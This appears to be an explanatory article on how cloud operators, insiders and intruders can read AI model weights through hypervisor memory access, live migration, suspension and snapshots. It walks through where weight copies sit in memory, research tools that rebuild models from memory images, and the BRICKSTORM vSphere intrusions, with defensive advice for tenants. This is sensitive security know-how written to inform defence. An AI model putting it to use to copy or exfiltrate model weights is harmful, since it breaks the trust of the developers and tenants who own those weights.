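# Live migration, snapshots and hypervisor access to the memory of running AI models

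## Why the host can read a virtual machine's memory

A virtual machine is a computer made of software. It has its own operating system, memory and devices but shares a physical server with other virtual machines. The hypervisor is the host software that creates virtual machines and assigns them memory and devices. Because it manages a virtual machine's memory, it can also read that memory, save it to a file, or copy it to another server while the virtual machine runs. When an AI model runs in the virtual machine, the memory holds the model's weights, so copying the memory can also copy the model.

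The operator is the company that runs the physical machines, including its staff and software. The tenant rents the machines and runs the model on them. The physical server is called the host, and the virtual machine is called the guest. Host memory is the server's main memory, attached to the CPU. GPU memory, usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), is on the accelerator and holds the model's weights during computation.

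### Why weights lie in memory unencrypted

An AI model's weights are numbers. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, defines them as all the learnable parameters that a developer derives by training the model on massive datasets. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems*, a 2025 design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. Anyone who copies the weights gets the result of the training without paying for the data, research or computing time.

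To answer a request, the processor multiplies weights by input values in each layer. One output of a layer has the form y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where each x is an input and each w is a weight. The processor needs the unencrypted weights because an ordinary cipher such as AES turns a weight into bits that have no arithmetical relation to it, so the same sum over encrypted weights would give noise.

Cryptographers have ways around this. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on encrypted numbers, and multi-party computation splits a calculation among several parties so that none holds all the values. In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged that homomorphic encryption was not mature enough for inference (running a trained model on new inputs) at the scale and speed AI services need. *OTRO* (2026), a paper on confidential model serving, rated both methods too slow for interactive use.

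Disk encryption protects the weights at rest and network encryption protects them in transit, but neither protects them in use. The operating system decrypts the weight file when it reads the file into memory, and a program decrypts a network message when it receives one. On an ordinary machine, the weights are then in memory as plaintext. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists weights, prompts and generated text among the data that are in plaintext in host memory and on the links between processors during inference. If the guest encrypts its own disk, it keeps the disk key in its memory for as long as it uses the disk, so a host that can read the memory can usually get the key as well.

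Only the processor chip needs the plaintext. The memory outside the chip could hold ciphertext if the chip decrypted each value on its way in, which is how confidential computing works. An ordinary virtual machine has no such protection against its host.

### How a guest gets its memory

Programs work with virtual addresses. The operating system keeps page tables, which assign each block of virtual addresses (a page, commonly 4 KiB) to a block of physical memory, and the processor uses these tables to find the data. A guest operating system keeps page tables too, but the "physical" addresses in them are only another layer of numbering. The hypervisor keeps its own tables for that layer, and the processor applies both sets in turn:

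guest virtual address → guest physical address → host physical address

The guest controls the translation to a guest physical address, and the hypervisor controls the translation from there to real memory. AMD calls the hypervisor's page tables nested page tables, and Intel calls them extended page tables. Before these existed, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the vendor Confidential.ai, the hypervisor intercepted every change that the guest made to its page tables and repeated it in a "shadow" set, which greatly reduced speed. With nested tables, the guest edits its own tables freely. The processor hands control to the hypervisor only when it finds no valid entry in the hypervisor's tables, typically because the guest needs more memory.

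The host keeps its access to a page when the nested tables map that page to a guest. With KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, for example, the host runs an ordinary program for each virtual machine, often QEMU, which sets aside some of its own memory and registers it with KVM as a memory slot. According to Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive KVM (Kernel-based Virtual Machine) API Documentation*, the program supplies the guest physical address where the slot begins, the size of the slot, and the address of the same memory within the program. Either ordinary memory or a file can back the slot. The guest's entire memory is therefore part of a host program's memory.

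The host's access to guest memory is deliberate. *The x86 kvm shadow mmu*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, requires Linux's normal memory management to stay in control of guest memory so that the host can swap guest pages to disk, move them and merge identical ones. It also requires KVM to report which pages the guest has written to, because live migration depends on it.

The host kernel can also reach these pages through the direct map, a standing mapping of physical memory into the kernel's own address space. Gowans (2024) told kernel developers in *Unmapping KVM Guest Memory from Host Kernel* that all of a KVM guest's memory stays in this map when the host backs it with ordinary memory. Some developers want to remove guest memory from the map because Spectre-type flaws, in which a processor leaks data while executing instructions speculatively, can expose whatever the kernel has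 mapped. Progress has been slow. LWN, a news site on Linux development, reports that memory outside the direct map is harder to manage and can reduce performance, and Kalyazin (2026) posted the twelfth version of one set of patches, *Direct Map Removal Support for guest_memfd*, in April 2026. The patches would protect against such leaks but would not stop a hostile host, because a kernel that writes its own page tables can map the pages again.

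### One read of one page

Suppose that a memory slot begins at guest physical address 4 GiB, and that the host program holds the same memory from its own address A onwards. A page of weights lies at guest physical address 5 GiB, which is 1 GiB into the slot. The host program has that page at A + 1 GiB. In general:

host program's address = A + (guest physical address − start of slot)

The program reads this address as it would read any of its own variables. The processor uses the host's page tables to translate the address to the physical page that the guest is using, and returns the bytes. If the weights take 16 bits each, a 4 KiB page contains 2,048 of them.

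When the host reads a guest's memory, the read does not pass through the guest's page tables, so permissions the guest has set there have no effect. The guest keeps running, with no fault and no log entry. Host software routinely makes such reads because it has to read and write the guest's buffers to emulate a disk or a network card.

If the host has only a guest virtual address, it must first translate that address using the guest's page tables. Those tables are also in guest memory, and KVM already reads them when it handles some page faults. An ordinary hypervisor can also read and change the guest's registers, because the processor writes them to a save area each time the guest stops and the hypervisor takes over.

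Kernel developers Reshetova and Bilbao write in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* that the host traditionally has "unlimited access to guest data". Their description is no milder than that of Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in making this access sound alarming.

### Devices that reach memory directly

Network cards, disks and GPUs can use direct memory access (DMA) to copy data to and from memory without a CPU instruction for each byte. Commonly, a program on the CPU places a model's weights in host memory, and the GPU fetches them from there by DMA. *VFIO*, in the Linux kernel documentation, covers the framework for assigning physical devices to virtual machines. It describes a device's read and write access to system memory as the greatest risk to the integrity of the whole system.

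The input–output memory management unit (IOMMU) limits that risk. It uses its own page tables to translate the addresses that devices issue, and it blocks transfers to memory that those tables do not cover. When the operator assigns a GPU to a guest, the host enters the guest's pages in the tables for that GPU, so the GPU can reach only those pages.

The IOMMU cannot always separate devices from one another. Two functions on one card may exchange data without sending it through the IOMMU, and some bridges between devices redirect traffic before it reaches the IOMMU. An older type of bridge makes all the traffic from devices behind it look like its own. Linux therefore treats devices it cannot separate as one group with one owner. VFIO also has a mode without IOMMU protection, which an administrator can turn on through a parameter with "unsafe" in its name.

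On an ordinary server, the host fills in the IOMMU's tables. The IOMMU can therefore block another tenant's GPU from accessing the weights, but it can't block the operator, who can add a guest's pages to the tables of any device on the server.

### Four cases of operator access

According to Asad and colleagues, a fully privileged hypervisor can read and write any region of host memory, change the nested page tables, control the guest's devices, and pause, snapshot or migrate the guest at will. It has these powers whoever gives the commands, but which defences work depends a good deal on who that is.

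Honest operators routinely copy the memory of virtual machines. Live migration moves a running virtual machine to another host with only a brief pause. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google staff, explains that cloud companies use migration to upgrade software, replace hardware and patch firmware while keeping to their service agreements. In ordinary live migration, the hypervisors on both hosts handle the entire transfer and have full access to the machine's memory. A memory snapshot is a saved copy of a machine's memory, not its disk. A crash dump is a file of memory contents that software writes when a program, the guest or the host fails. Operators can also use memory introspection to read a running guest's memory from the host without the guest's help.

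A dishonest employee has a valid login and the operator's own tools. Operators guard against misuse with background checks, access audits and divided networks. Asad and colleagues call such controls administrative rather than cryptographic. They may deter or expose misuse, but the employee still has technical access. Amazon's cloud division designed its Nitro System to prevent operator access entirely, and an outside party reviewed the design. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite Nitro as an example of this kind of restriction, but say that outsiders find such restrictions hard to verify. They also warn that an operator who cannot log in to a virtual machine may still be able to copy or reconfigure it through the administration interfaces.

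With some providers, the dishonest person could be the machine's owner. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes Manifold's computing network, which hardware providers can join without permission and which is meant to protect model weights from the owner of the machine.

**An intruder who has taken over the host** has whatever powers the host software has. The intruder may come in over the network or break out of another tenant's virtual machine. Reshetova and Bilbao stress that a tenant can distrust the host without accusing the operator of malice, because the host is a large body of software with many places to attack.

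*BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), by the American agencies CISA and NSA and Canada's Cyber Centre, describes malware that the agencies attribute to actors sponsored by the Chinese state. The actors targeted VMware vSphere, a widely used virtualization product. From its management console, they could steal cloned snapshots of virtual machines and extract credentials from them. A cloned snapshot need not include memory, so the report does not prove that anyone has taken model weights from a snapshot. However, the same console access would expose a memory snapshot of a model server if one existed.

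A court or a government may compel an operator to hand over data that the operator would rather protect. Audits and approval rules offer little protection, because the company that enforces them is the one that must comply with the order. It also has physical possession of the servers. Asad and colleagues state that AMD's protection is designed for a cloud company that cannot be trusted as operator of the hypervisor but can be trusted not to physically attack the running hardware. That assumption is fair for an employee who works remotely, but much harder to defend for a company acting under orders from a state.

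Reading live memory requires access to the right host while the job is running. Routine copying also leaves the memory's contents in places where others can get them. A snapshot or crash dump is a file that may sit on storage with different administrators and can outlast the job by months. An employee can copy the file, an intruder can find it, and a court can order the operator to produce it. Migration sends the same contents across a network. The operator's maintenance and backup settings therefore affect how much data could be stolen, even if the operator has good intentions.

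### Confidential machines, GPUs and attestation

A confidential VM is a virtual machine whose private memory the processor encrypts and keeps from the hypervisor. The main versions on x86 servers are AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. Both combine encryption with checks on page ownership, so the host can no longer get a model's weights by reading the pages that hold them. The host still schedules the VM and can stop it at any time.

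The shared buffer, or bounce buffer, is memory that a confidential VM leaves open to the host to exchange data with devices. The debug attribute is a setting that lets the host read a confidential VM's private memory, so a tenant with weights to protect must make sure it is off. A migration agent is a trusted component that checks the destination and passes on the keys when the operator moves a confidential VM.

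In confidential GPU mode, the GPU blocks host access to its memory and encrypts its traffic with a confidential VM. NVIDIA offers this mode on its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, including the H100 and B200. If a job loads its weights through the CPU, the GPU mode alone is not enough to protect them, because they would still be in plaintext in host memory on their way to the GPU.

In attestation, the hardware signs a report of what is running and how it is configured. The tenant checks this report before releasing any secret, such as the key that decrypts the weights. The report identifies the code but doesn't show that the code is sound. Asad and colleagues point out that the hardware will correctly measure and sign for an image that contains a back door, so the tenant has to know beforehand which measurements belong to software it trusts.

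## Finding where the weights lie, and whether a memory image is enough to steal them

A tenant who wants to protect a model needs to know how many copies of it are in memory. There is usually more than one, because loading the model from disk to the GPU leaves copies along the way, and features that speed up restarts or save progress add others.

### Listing the copies

The table covers a server whose GPUs have their own memory. Its last column is for direct storage-to-GPU loading, in which a disk or network card sends a file to GPU memory without first copying it to host memory. NVIDIA's version is GPUDirect Storage.

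| Copy | How long it usually lasts | Does direct loading remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight files in the file cache | Until Linux needs the space; often survives a restart of the program | Yes |
| The loader's own buffers | Until loading ends, though the bytes can stay longer | Yes |
| Pinned transfer buffers | Until the program releases them or ends | Yes for loading, but other transfers still use them |
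| Weights in GPU memory | As long as the process that owns the memory | No |
| Layers or optimizer state moved to host memory | The whole job | No |
| Checkpoints and saved programs in host memory | Until the next one replaces them, or until they are on disk | No |

Linux keeps the contents of files it has read in spare memory, called the page cache, so that it can read them again without using the disk. Many weight files use the safetensors format, which stores each tensor (an array of numbers, such as one layer's weights) in one continuous block. A program can map such a file into its address space, and Linux then reads each part when the program first accesses it. *DeepServe* (2025), a paper on a large serving system, describes a cluster manager that predicts which models will need more capacity and loads them into the page cache in advance. A host's memory can therefore contain a model's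 weights before the model has answered any requests.

Disk encryption leaves the weights in plaintext in the page cache. If the tenant instead encrypts the weight file and the loader decrypts it, the cache holds ciphertext and the plaintext first appears in the loader's buffers.

A framework such as PyTorch often copies the weights from the page cache into its own memory. *The Ingestion Tax* (2026) examines this copying on machines where it is unnecessary because the GPU can read host memory directly. On some of these machines the CPU and GPU share a single memory, and on others a fast link connects their separate memories. On either kind, the GPU may read weights from host memory throughout the job, so protecting only the GPU's own memory would leave the weights exposed.

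For DMA, the memory has to stay in one place, so the program "pins" it, which stops the operating system from moving it or swapping it to disk. Some loaders pass the weights through a small pinned buffer piece by piece. Others pin the memory where the weights already are, so the pinned area holds the whole model. *UMLoad* (2026), on faster model loading, points out that pinning certain file mappings makes the operating system copy their pages, which creates another copy of the weights. When a program frees memory, Linux by default doesn't erase it until just before giving it to another program.

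Direct loading avoids all these copies when it works. According to *UMLoad*, it needs changes to the framework's loading code and works only on supported configurations. On the DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA computer, GPUDirect Storage runs only in a compatibility mode that lacks the direct path. A tenant should therefore check which mode is active, since having the feature installed doesn't guarantee direct loading.

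Ending a serving program normally frees its GPU memory, but Dynamo, NVIDIA's open-source software for serving models across many GPUs, can keep the weights there. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate process for each GPU that owns the memory holding the weights. When the serving program crashes, a replacement attaches to the existing weights. With a second program standing by, recovery took less than 7 seconds, 13 to 29 times faster than an ordinary restart. The paper reports 5,762 restarts on one cluster in 18 weeks, so operators have good reason to want faster recovery. But if a tenant stops the serving program and leaves the process that owns the memory running, the weights stay in GPU memory.

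Dynamo can also save a fully started program to disk and restore it later. It first moves the GPU's contents into host memory, so even weights that went directly to the GPU can end up there. When the separate process owns the weights, Dynamo can leave them out of the saved program.

Copies can also spread between servers. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a report from Scitix.AI, describes copying a model from the GPUs of one server to those of others in the same rack without going through host memory. Each receiving server needed a 64-byte handle and about 10 milliseconds to map the sender's memory, and filling all the new copies took about 0.32 seconds. The inventory should therefore include every server on which the job may start a new copy, even if that server is idle now.

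When a model is too large for GPU memory, the serving program may keep some of its layers in host memory for the whole job. Training programs can do the same with optimizer state, the values that the training algorithm keeps to calculate each weight update. They may also copy a checkpoint to host memory and write it to disk in the background, so that the GPUs can resume training sooner.

A tenant can check much of this from inside the guest. On Linux, the `fincore` command shows how much of a file is in the page cache, and a listing of `/dev/shm`, a directory that Linux keeps in memory, shows any weight files a loader has put there. NVIDIA's `nvidia-smi` shows how much GPU memory is in use. The tenant can run all three after the model has loaded and again after the serving program has stopped, to see what is still in memory. These checks do not show copies that the operator made from outside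 the guest.

### How much one host holds

The size of a copy is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes 140 GB. If the page cache, the framework and the GPUs all hold a full copy at once, the job has 420 GB of weights in memory, 280 GB of it in host memory. Loaders that read the file in pieces need much less host memory for the framework's copy.

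Training needs more memory. In mixed-precision training, the GPU does most of its arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, while the program keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights because many updates are too small to register in 16 bits. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient (the direction and size of the change that would reduce the model's error) and one of the gradient's square.

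| Item | Bytes per parameter | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 140 GB |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 | 140 GB |
| 32-bit weights | 4 | 280 GB |
| Average gradient | 4 | 280 GB |
| Average squared gradient | 4 | 280 GB |
| Total | 16 | 1,120 GB |

Intermediate results and working buffers take up memory beyond this total. A thief who wants only to run the model needs just the 16-bit weights, which make up an eighth of it. The 32-bit weights would also work, and a job may move those to host memory along with the optimizer state.

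What one host's memory can reveal depends on how the training job splits this data. Suppose the job runs on eight hosts with eight GPUs each and divides everything evenly. Each GPU then holds 17.5 GB and each host 140 GB. The complete 16-bit model is also 140 GB, but each host holds an eighth of every item in the table, so it has only an eighth of the weights.

The job might instead give each host all the 16-bit weights and gradients and divide only the remaining 840 GB. Each host then holds 140 + 140 + 105 = 385 GB, including the whole model.

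Splitting the weights evenly gives less protection than it seems to, because programs of this type usually collect a layer's weights from all the other GPUs before a GPU computes that layer, then discard them. A single image of one host's memory would contain its eighth of the weights and perhaps a layer or two more. A host that read its GPUs' memory repeatedly during one pass through the model could, in principle, copy every layer.

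For inference, one host is often enough for a very large model. Zhu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on a server with four GPUs. The model's file is 805 GB, about half a byte per parameter, because the developer stores the weights at low precision. Each GPU held 217 GB, for a total of 868 GB. This is more than the file size partly because each GPU had its own copy of some weights. At half a byte per parameter, Kimi-K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take about 1.4 TB and need more than one such server.

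### Rebuilding a model from a memory image

A memory image is a long run of bytes. To use it, a thief has to find out which bytes are weights, where each tensor begins and ends, and which layer it belongs to.

Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychiatry*, showed that software can automatically recover a model from memory images. They wrote their tool, AiP, for investigators who need to examine a model after an accident or attack and cannot get it from its developer. AiP needs an image of main memory and an image of GPU memory. It first finds the Python process in main memory and searches the list of objects that Python keeps for memory management until it finds the model. It then collects the names and shapes of the layers and looks for the matching tensor records, each of which contains a pointer to the weights in GPU memory. AiP reads the weights, builds an empty model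 of the same shape in a new process, and loads the weights into it.

The researchers tested five model designs in three versions each of PyTorch and TensorFlow, 30 models in all. The largest had 94.6 million weights. AiP recovered every weight of every model, and the rebuilt models scored exactly the same as the originals on test data. Recovery took between 74 seconds and 11 minutes for the PyTorch models, and almost six hours for the slowest TensorFlow model. The researchers also took ten memory images, five minutes apart, of each of two models during training, and recovered a working model from every image.

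The images came from tools running on the machine itself, not from a hypervisor. For main memory this makes little difference, because a hypervisor can read the same pages. But the GPU image came from NVIDIA's debugger, and an operator would need another way to get it.

Weights and layer shapes are not always enough to run a model, because developers often write their own code for some layers. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) presents ZEN, a tool that also recovers a running model's compiled Python code from memory. ZEN compares this code with a library of known open models, picks the closest match, and patches it with whatever the developer changed or added.

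The team tested ZEN on seven base models and fourteen customized versions. The largest was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. ZEN identified the right base model each time and got all 21 models running again, with performance that matched or nearly matched the original. Thirteen of the fourteen customized models would not have run from the weights and architecture alone. The check was fairly loose for the Llama models, where the researchers read the output for 100 text samples and judged whether it was reasonable.

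ZEN's result is stronger for code than for weights. ZEN leaves the recovery of weights to earlier methods such as AiP, and the paper describes capturing only main memory. Each of the fourteen customized models was derived from a base model in ZEN's library, which would not be true of a model whose code a company had written from scratch.

The researchers assume that no hardware memory encryption interferes with taking the image. They note that encrypting the model's files would not stop ZEN. The earlier team similarly noted that protected execution environments can prevent someone from taking an image but would not stop AiP from reading one.

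Both experiments used one machine with one GPU, and the largest model was about a two-hundredth the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so they provide little evidence about a frontier model that runs across many hosts. To steal a model split this way, a thief would need images from enough hosts to cover all the weights, and would have to work out how the parts fit together. The programs on those hosts need that information to run the model, so it should be in their memory too, but nobody in either study tried to recover it.

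A thief can image the hosts of an inference job at different times, since the weights do not change. Images of a training job would come from different steps unless the thief paused all the hosts at once. The mismatch might matter little late in training, when each step changes the weights only slightly, though neither team tested this. Splitting a model across hosts makes theft more work for an intruder on one host, but is a much smaller obstacle for an operator that runs all of them.

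### When the thief has only GPU memory

AiP needs data from main memory to interpret GPU memory. In *AI Psychiatry*, Oygenblik and colleagues say it is impossible to tell where tensors start and end in GPU memory without that data, because the weights are stored in consecutive, unlabelled buffers. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attack in which a program reads the memory of another program on the same GPU. The researchers copied a model's weights in about a minute and a half and compared simple statistics, such as the average and the share of zeros, with those of known models. This reliably identified the model's family without data from main memory, even after fine-tuning. They left the recovery of a working model to future research.

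*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) assumes a better-informed thief, who knows the model's architecture and has at least one correct pair of input and output. This thief already knows the size of each tensor and the order of the layers, and only has to put the pieces of memory in the right order. Ordinary serving software makes that easy. PyTorch and vLLM, a common program for serving language models, reserve large contiguous areas of memory and fill them in layer order, and the weights then stay in place while the service runs. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, contiguous physical memory backed 91% of the address ranges.

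The researchers grouped neighbouring pages into segments and tried different orders until the model gave the known output. They could rebuild models of up to 11 GB in about eight hours. Llama 3.1 8B would take 16 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, so the test doesn't demonstrate the theft of even a small modern language model. But it shows that GPU memory can be interpreted on its own when the thief knows the architecture, which is public for any open model and for many models derived from one.

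### Scrambling the layout

CloakLM is also a defence, and it removes that regularity. It places the layers in random order when the model loads, then scatters each tensor over non-adjacent 2 MB physical pages, and it can repeat this while the model runs. The GPU's page tables record where everything is, so the serving program uses the same addresses as before and reads the correct values. Someone who copies the physical memory gets the pages in a meaningless order. CloakLM also adds dummy traffic to the PCIe link between CPU and GPU to hinder anyone who intercepts it.

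Scrambling reduced the continuous share of Llama 3.1's memory from 91% to 2.4%. The same attack then did not succeed in its eight hours, even on models as small as 64 MB. This is unsurprising because 64 MB is 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders.

But a thief need not guess the order blindly. The *GPUBreach* experiment suggests that layers have recognizable statistics, and a thief who has the open model the target was derived from could compare pages with it directly. Jain and colleagues did not test this kind of attack, so their result applies only to a thief who tries one order after another.

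The overhead is low. The researchers measured no slowdown in normal operation, and one reshuffle takes roughly 1.5 seconds per GPU. Performance stayed stable when they reshuffled every 1,500 steps of inference and dropped when they reshuffled more often. The dummy traffic adds 9.1 seconds to loading time for the 8-billion-parameter model and 35.5 seconds for one with 30 billion. They tested only inference, on models of up to 30 billion parameters.

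CloakLM is unsuitable for a tenant who distrusts the operator. It describes its goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy" and assumes that the host's operating system and hypervisor are honest. An attacker who controls the hypervisor, or who can read the page mappings, can defeat any defence that relies on layout in software alone. The serving program has to be able to find its weights, so the information needed to undo the scrambling is in memory that the host can read. The scrambling might not affect AiP's method at all, because that method follows the program's own addresses, which CloakLM leaves valid.

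CloakLM may still help against a neighbour on the same hardware who can copy GPU memory but cannot see into the guest. But a tenant should assume that the operator can recover the model from a memory image of an ordinary guest and its GPUs.

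## Live migration, suspension and snapshots of ordinary virtual machines

Live migration, suspension and memory snapshots each copy the whole of a guest's memory, including any weights in it.

### How live migration copies memory

The simplest way to move a guest is to stop it, send its memory to the new host and start it again there. If the guest has 2,000 GB of memory and the network carries 12.5 GB per second (100 gigabits), the model is out of service for 160 seconds. Clark, Fraser and colleagues (2005), in *Live Migration of Virtual Machines*, described an early version of the method that hypervisors commonly use to avoid this, called pre-copy. They built it for Xen, an open-source hypervisor, and it works as follows:

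1. The source host asks a destination host to reserve enough memory for the guest.
2. The source sends every page of the guest's memory while the guest keeps running. Meanwhile, the hypervisor records which pages the guest changes.
3. The source sends the changed pages again and records the pages that change during that round. It repeats this for several rounds.
4. When further rounds would gain little, the source pauses the guest and sends the remaining pages and the state of the processor.
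5. The destination confirms that it has a complete copy and resumes the guest. The source may then discard its own copy.

Let M be the size of the memory, D the rate at which the guest changes it, and B the network's bandwidth. A round that sends S gigabytes takes S/B seconds. In that time the guest changes D × S/B gigabytes, which the next round has to send, so each round is D/B times the size of the one before. If the first full copy is round 0, then:

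data sent in round n = M(D/B)ⁿ

The table shows this calculation for the 2,000 GB guest, assuming it changes 2.5 GB of memory per second, so D/B is 0.2.

| Round | Data sent | Time | Data changed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 GB | 160 s | 400 GB |
| 1 | 400 GB | 32 s | 80 GB |
| 2 | 80 GB | 6.4 s | 16 GB |
| 3 | 16 GB | 1.3 s | 3.2 GB |
| 4 | 3.2 GB | 0.26 s | 0.64 GB |
| Pause | 0.64 GB | 0.05 s | None |

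After five rounds, 0.64 GB remains, and the guest stops for about 0.05 seconds while the source sends it. Reconnecting the network and devices adds slightly to this pause. The whole move takes about 200 seconds and sends a quarter more data than the guest's memory holds.

The formula assumes that the guest changes memory at a steady rate and always changes new pages, but real programs rewrite some pages repeatedly. Clark and colleagues call these pages the writable working set. Sending them every round is pointless, so their method leaves them for the pause. If the guest changes memory faster than the network can carry it, the rounds never shrink, and the hypervisor may as well stop the guest immediately and copy everything.

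During inference the weights do not change, so they cross the network once, in round 0. Someone who recorded only that round would have every weight that was in host memory. A training job can be much harder to migrate. In the earlier example of a model with 70 billion parameters, the 32-bit weights and the optimizer's two averages take up 840 GB. If the job kept all of this in host memory and rewrote it every 60 seconds, it would change 14 GB per second, which is more than the network in this example can carry. The pause would then last at least 67 seconds.

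Clark and colleagues measured pauses of 60 milliseconds for a game server and 210 milliseconds for a web server under a benchmark load. Cloud companies now use the same technique on a large scale. Google Cloud's *Live migration process during maintenance events* puts the usual disruption at much less than a second. According to Microsoft's documentation for Azure in China, the pause typically lasts no more than five seconds.

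Google Cloud migrates virtual machines for routine maintenance and to move them off hardware that is starting to fail. Azure does the latter too, and also migrates machines to distribute them better across its hosts, so a tenant's machine may be migrated even when there is no fault.

Tenants can usually find out about a migration. Google Cloud notifies the guest beforehand and records the migration in the tenant's logs. Azure's portal doesn't announce live migrations that need no reboot, but the guest can query the Scheduled Events service, which typically gives 15 minutes' notice and occasionally only 30 seconds. The operator issues these notices, so tenants can't rely on them to reveal a copy that the operator wants to hide.

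### Who can read the memory during a move

Besides the hypervisors on both hosts, anyone who can capture traffic between the hosts can read the guest's memory if the transfer is unencrypted.

*vSphere and BRICKSTORM Malware* (Carrera, 2026), a guide from Google's security company Mandiant, recommends protecting vMotion, the live migration feature of VMware vSphere, by setting encryption to "Required" for the virtual machine and putting migration traffic on a network that other networks cannot reach. Carrera is concerned about passwords and keys in memory, but model weights in memory travel in the same stream.

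Encrypting the transfer protects the data only on the link between the hosts. Both hosts can decrypt the traffic, so an administrator or intruder with full control of either one can still read all the transferred data. Google Cloud authenticates the connection between the hosts, which makes it hard for an outsider's machine to pose as the destination. But the operator chooses the destination, so someone with the operator's powers could send the guest to any host they control.

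Migration also leaves copies behind, because both hosts have the guest's complete memory at the end of the pause. Clark and colleagues designed it this way so that the source can resume the guest if the destination fails. If the migration fails at that point, the guest continues at the source, but the destination still has a full copy. If it succeeds, the source may discard the original, but software can release memory without erasing it. The guest cannot check what either host did with its copy.

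Some maintenance doesn't send a virtual machine's memory over the network. Microsoft describes an Azure update that suspends the virtual machines in memory, restarts the host's operating system, and resumes them. The weights stay in the same server, but the new host software takes over memory that already contains them in plaintext.

### Suspension and memory snapshots

When an operator suspends a virtual machine, the host writes the machine's memory to storage and frees the server for other work. According to Google Cloud's *Suspend, stop, or reset Compute Engine instances*, the saved data consists of the guest operating system's memory, device state and application state. When the machine resumes, the host loads this data back and the programs continue where they stopped. A model server would then have its weights in memory without reading the model file again.

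Google Cloud keeps a suspended machine for up to 60 days, during which the tenant pays for the storage. It then terminates the machine, and the tenant can no longer access the saved memory. A tenant who needs to know when the underlying storage is erased would have to ask Google, because the 60-day limit only covers resuming the machine.

Google Cloud's *Suspend or resume a Compute Engine instance* rules out suspending several kinds of machine, including confidential VMs, machines with GPUs or TPUs (Google's own AI accelerators), and any machine with more than 208 GB of memory. Anyone with the right permission from the tenant can suspend the rest. The tenant should check who in its organization has that permission, because suspending a machine stores a copy of its memory, even if nobody intended to make one.

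A memory snapshot contains much the same data as a suspended machine, but the guest can keep running after the host takes the snapshot. Administrators use snapshots to return a machine to an earlier state, for example after a failed update. On VMware vSphere, the administrator can include memory in the snapshot or save only the disk.

The host writes the saved memory from outside the guest, so the guest's own disk encryption does not apply to it. Any encryption has to come from the host or the storage system, and the operator usually manages the key. VMware's virtual machine encryption takes its keys from a separate key server, and Carrera recommends it to protect against the theft of virtual disks and the offline analysis of memory snapshots. A thief who copies the files from storage then also needs access to the key server. But the host must have the key to run the machine, so the encryption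 doesn't stop an intruder who controls the host. Even a tenant who runs the key server can only prevent later use of the file, because the host had the plaintext when it wrote the snapshot.

People often say "snapshot" when they mean a copy of a disk, which exposes different things:

| Data | Disk snapshot | Memory snapshot or suspended machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weight file stored without encryption | Plaintext | Plaintext of whatever parts are in memory |
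| Weight file that the tenant encrypted | Ciphertext | Plaintext once a program has decrypted and loaded it |
| Key to the guest's encrypted disk | Normally absent or itself encrypted | Plaintext while the guest is using the disk |

A disk snapshot can contain weights from memory if the guest has written them to its own disk. A guest that runs short of memory may move pages to a swap file there, and a guest that hibernates writes most of its memory there. A tenant can keep readable weights out of disk snapshots by turning off swap and hibernation on machines that load weights, or by encrypting the disk space used for swap and hibernation.

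### Virtual machines stolen through vCenter

Attackers can misuse an operator's copying functions, as they did in intrusions that used the BRICKSTORM malware. vCenter, the management console of VMware vSphere, can create, snapshot and clone any virtual machine it manages. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025), which draws on Google's own investigations, reports that the intruders cloned important Windows servers in at least two cases. The targets included sign-on servers, password vaults and domain controllers, which hold an organization's user accounts.

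An intruder with a clone of a virtual machine can open its disk and copy the files, including the account database. The intruders never started the clones, so the security software installed on them never ran. In one case, the logs show that vCenter took less than five minutes to make the clone, and the intruder deleted it within half an hour.

CrowdStrike's *Unveiling WARP PANDA* reports that a group using the same malware extracted data from snapshots of running virtual machines and cloned domain controllers. CISA, NSA and Cyber Centre report that in the intrusion CISA investigated at a victim's site, the attackers instead copied the account databases directly from the domain controllers and took cryptographic keys from a sign-on server.

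These intruders wanted credentials, and none of the three reports describes a theft of model weights. The clones gave them the contents of disks but not of memory. Cloning a model server would give a thief the weight file, unless the tenant had encrypted it and kept the key somewhere else. A memory snapshot taken from the same console would get around the encryption.

Broadcom's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor to vSphere* attributes the intrusions to stolen administrator credentials. Broadcom owns VMware and is describing its own product, but Carrera, who works for another company, also attributes the intrusions to weak configuration and poor control of logins. The attackers did not need a flaw in the virtualization software. Carrera advises organizations to remove the rights to clone and export machines from ordinary administrator roles and reserve them for a closely audited emergency account. Carrera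 also recommends encrypting the most sensitive machines with keys from their own key server.

vCenter logs every clone and snapshot, and Yoder and colleagues recommend searching for clones that someone deleted soon after making them. However, the intruders stayed undetected for an average of 393 days, often longer than the victims kept their logs. A tenant on rented machines usually can't see these logs at all. It can ask the operator who may clone or snapshot its machines, and how long the operator keeps a record of it.

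### Which GPU machines these functions reach

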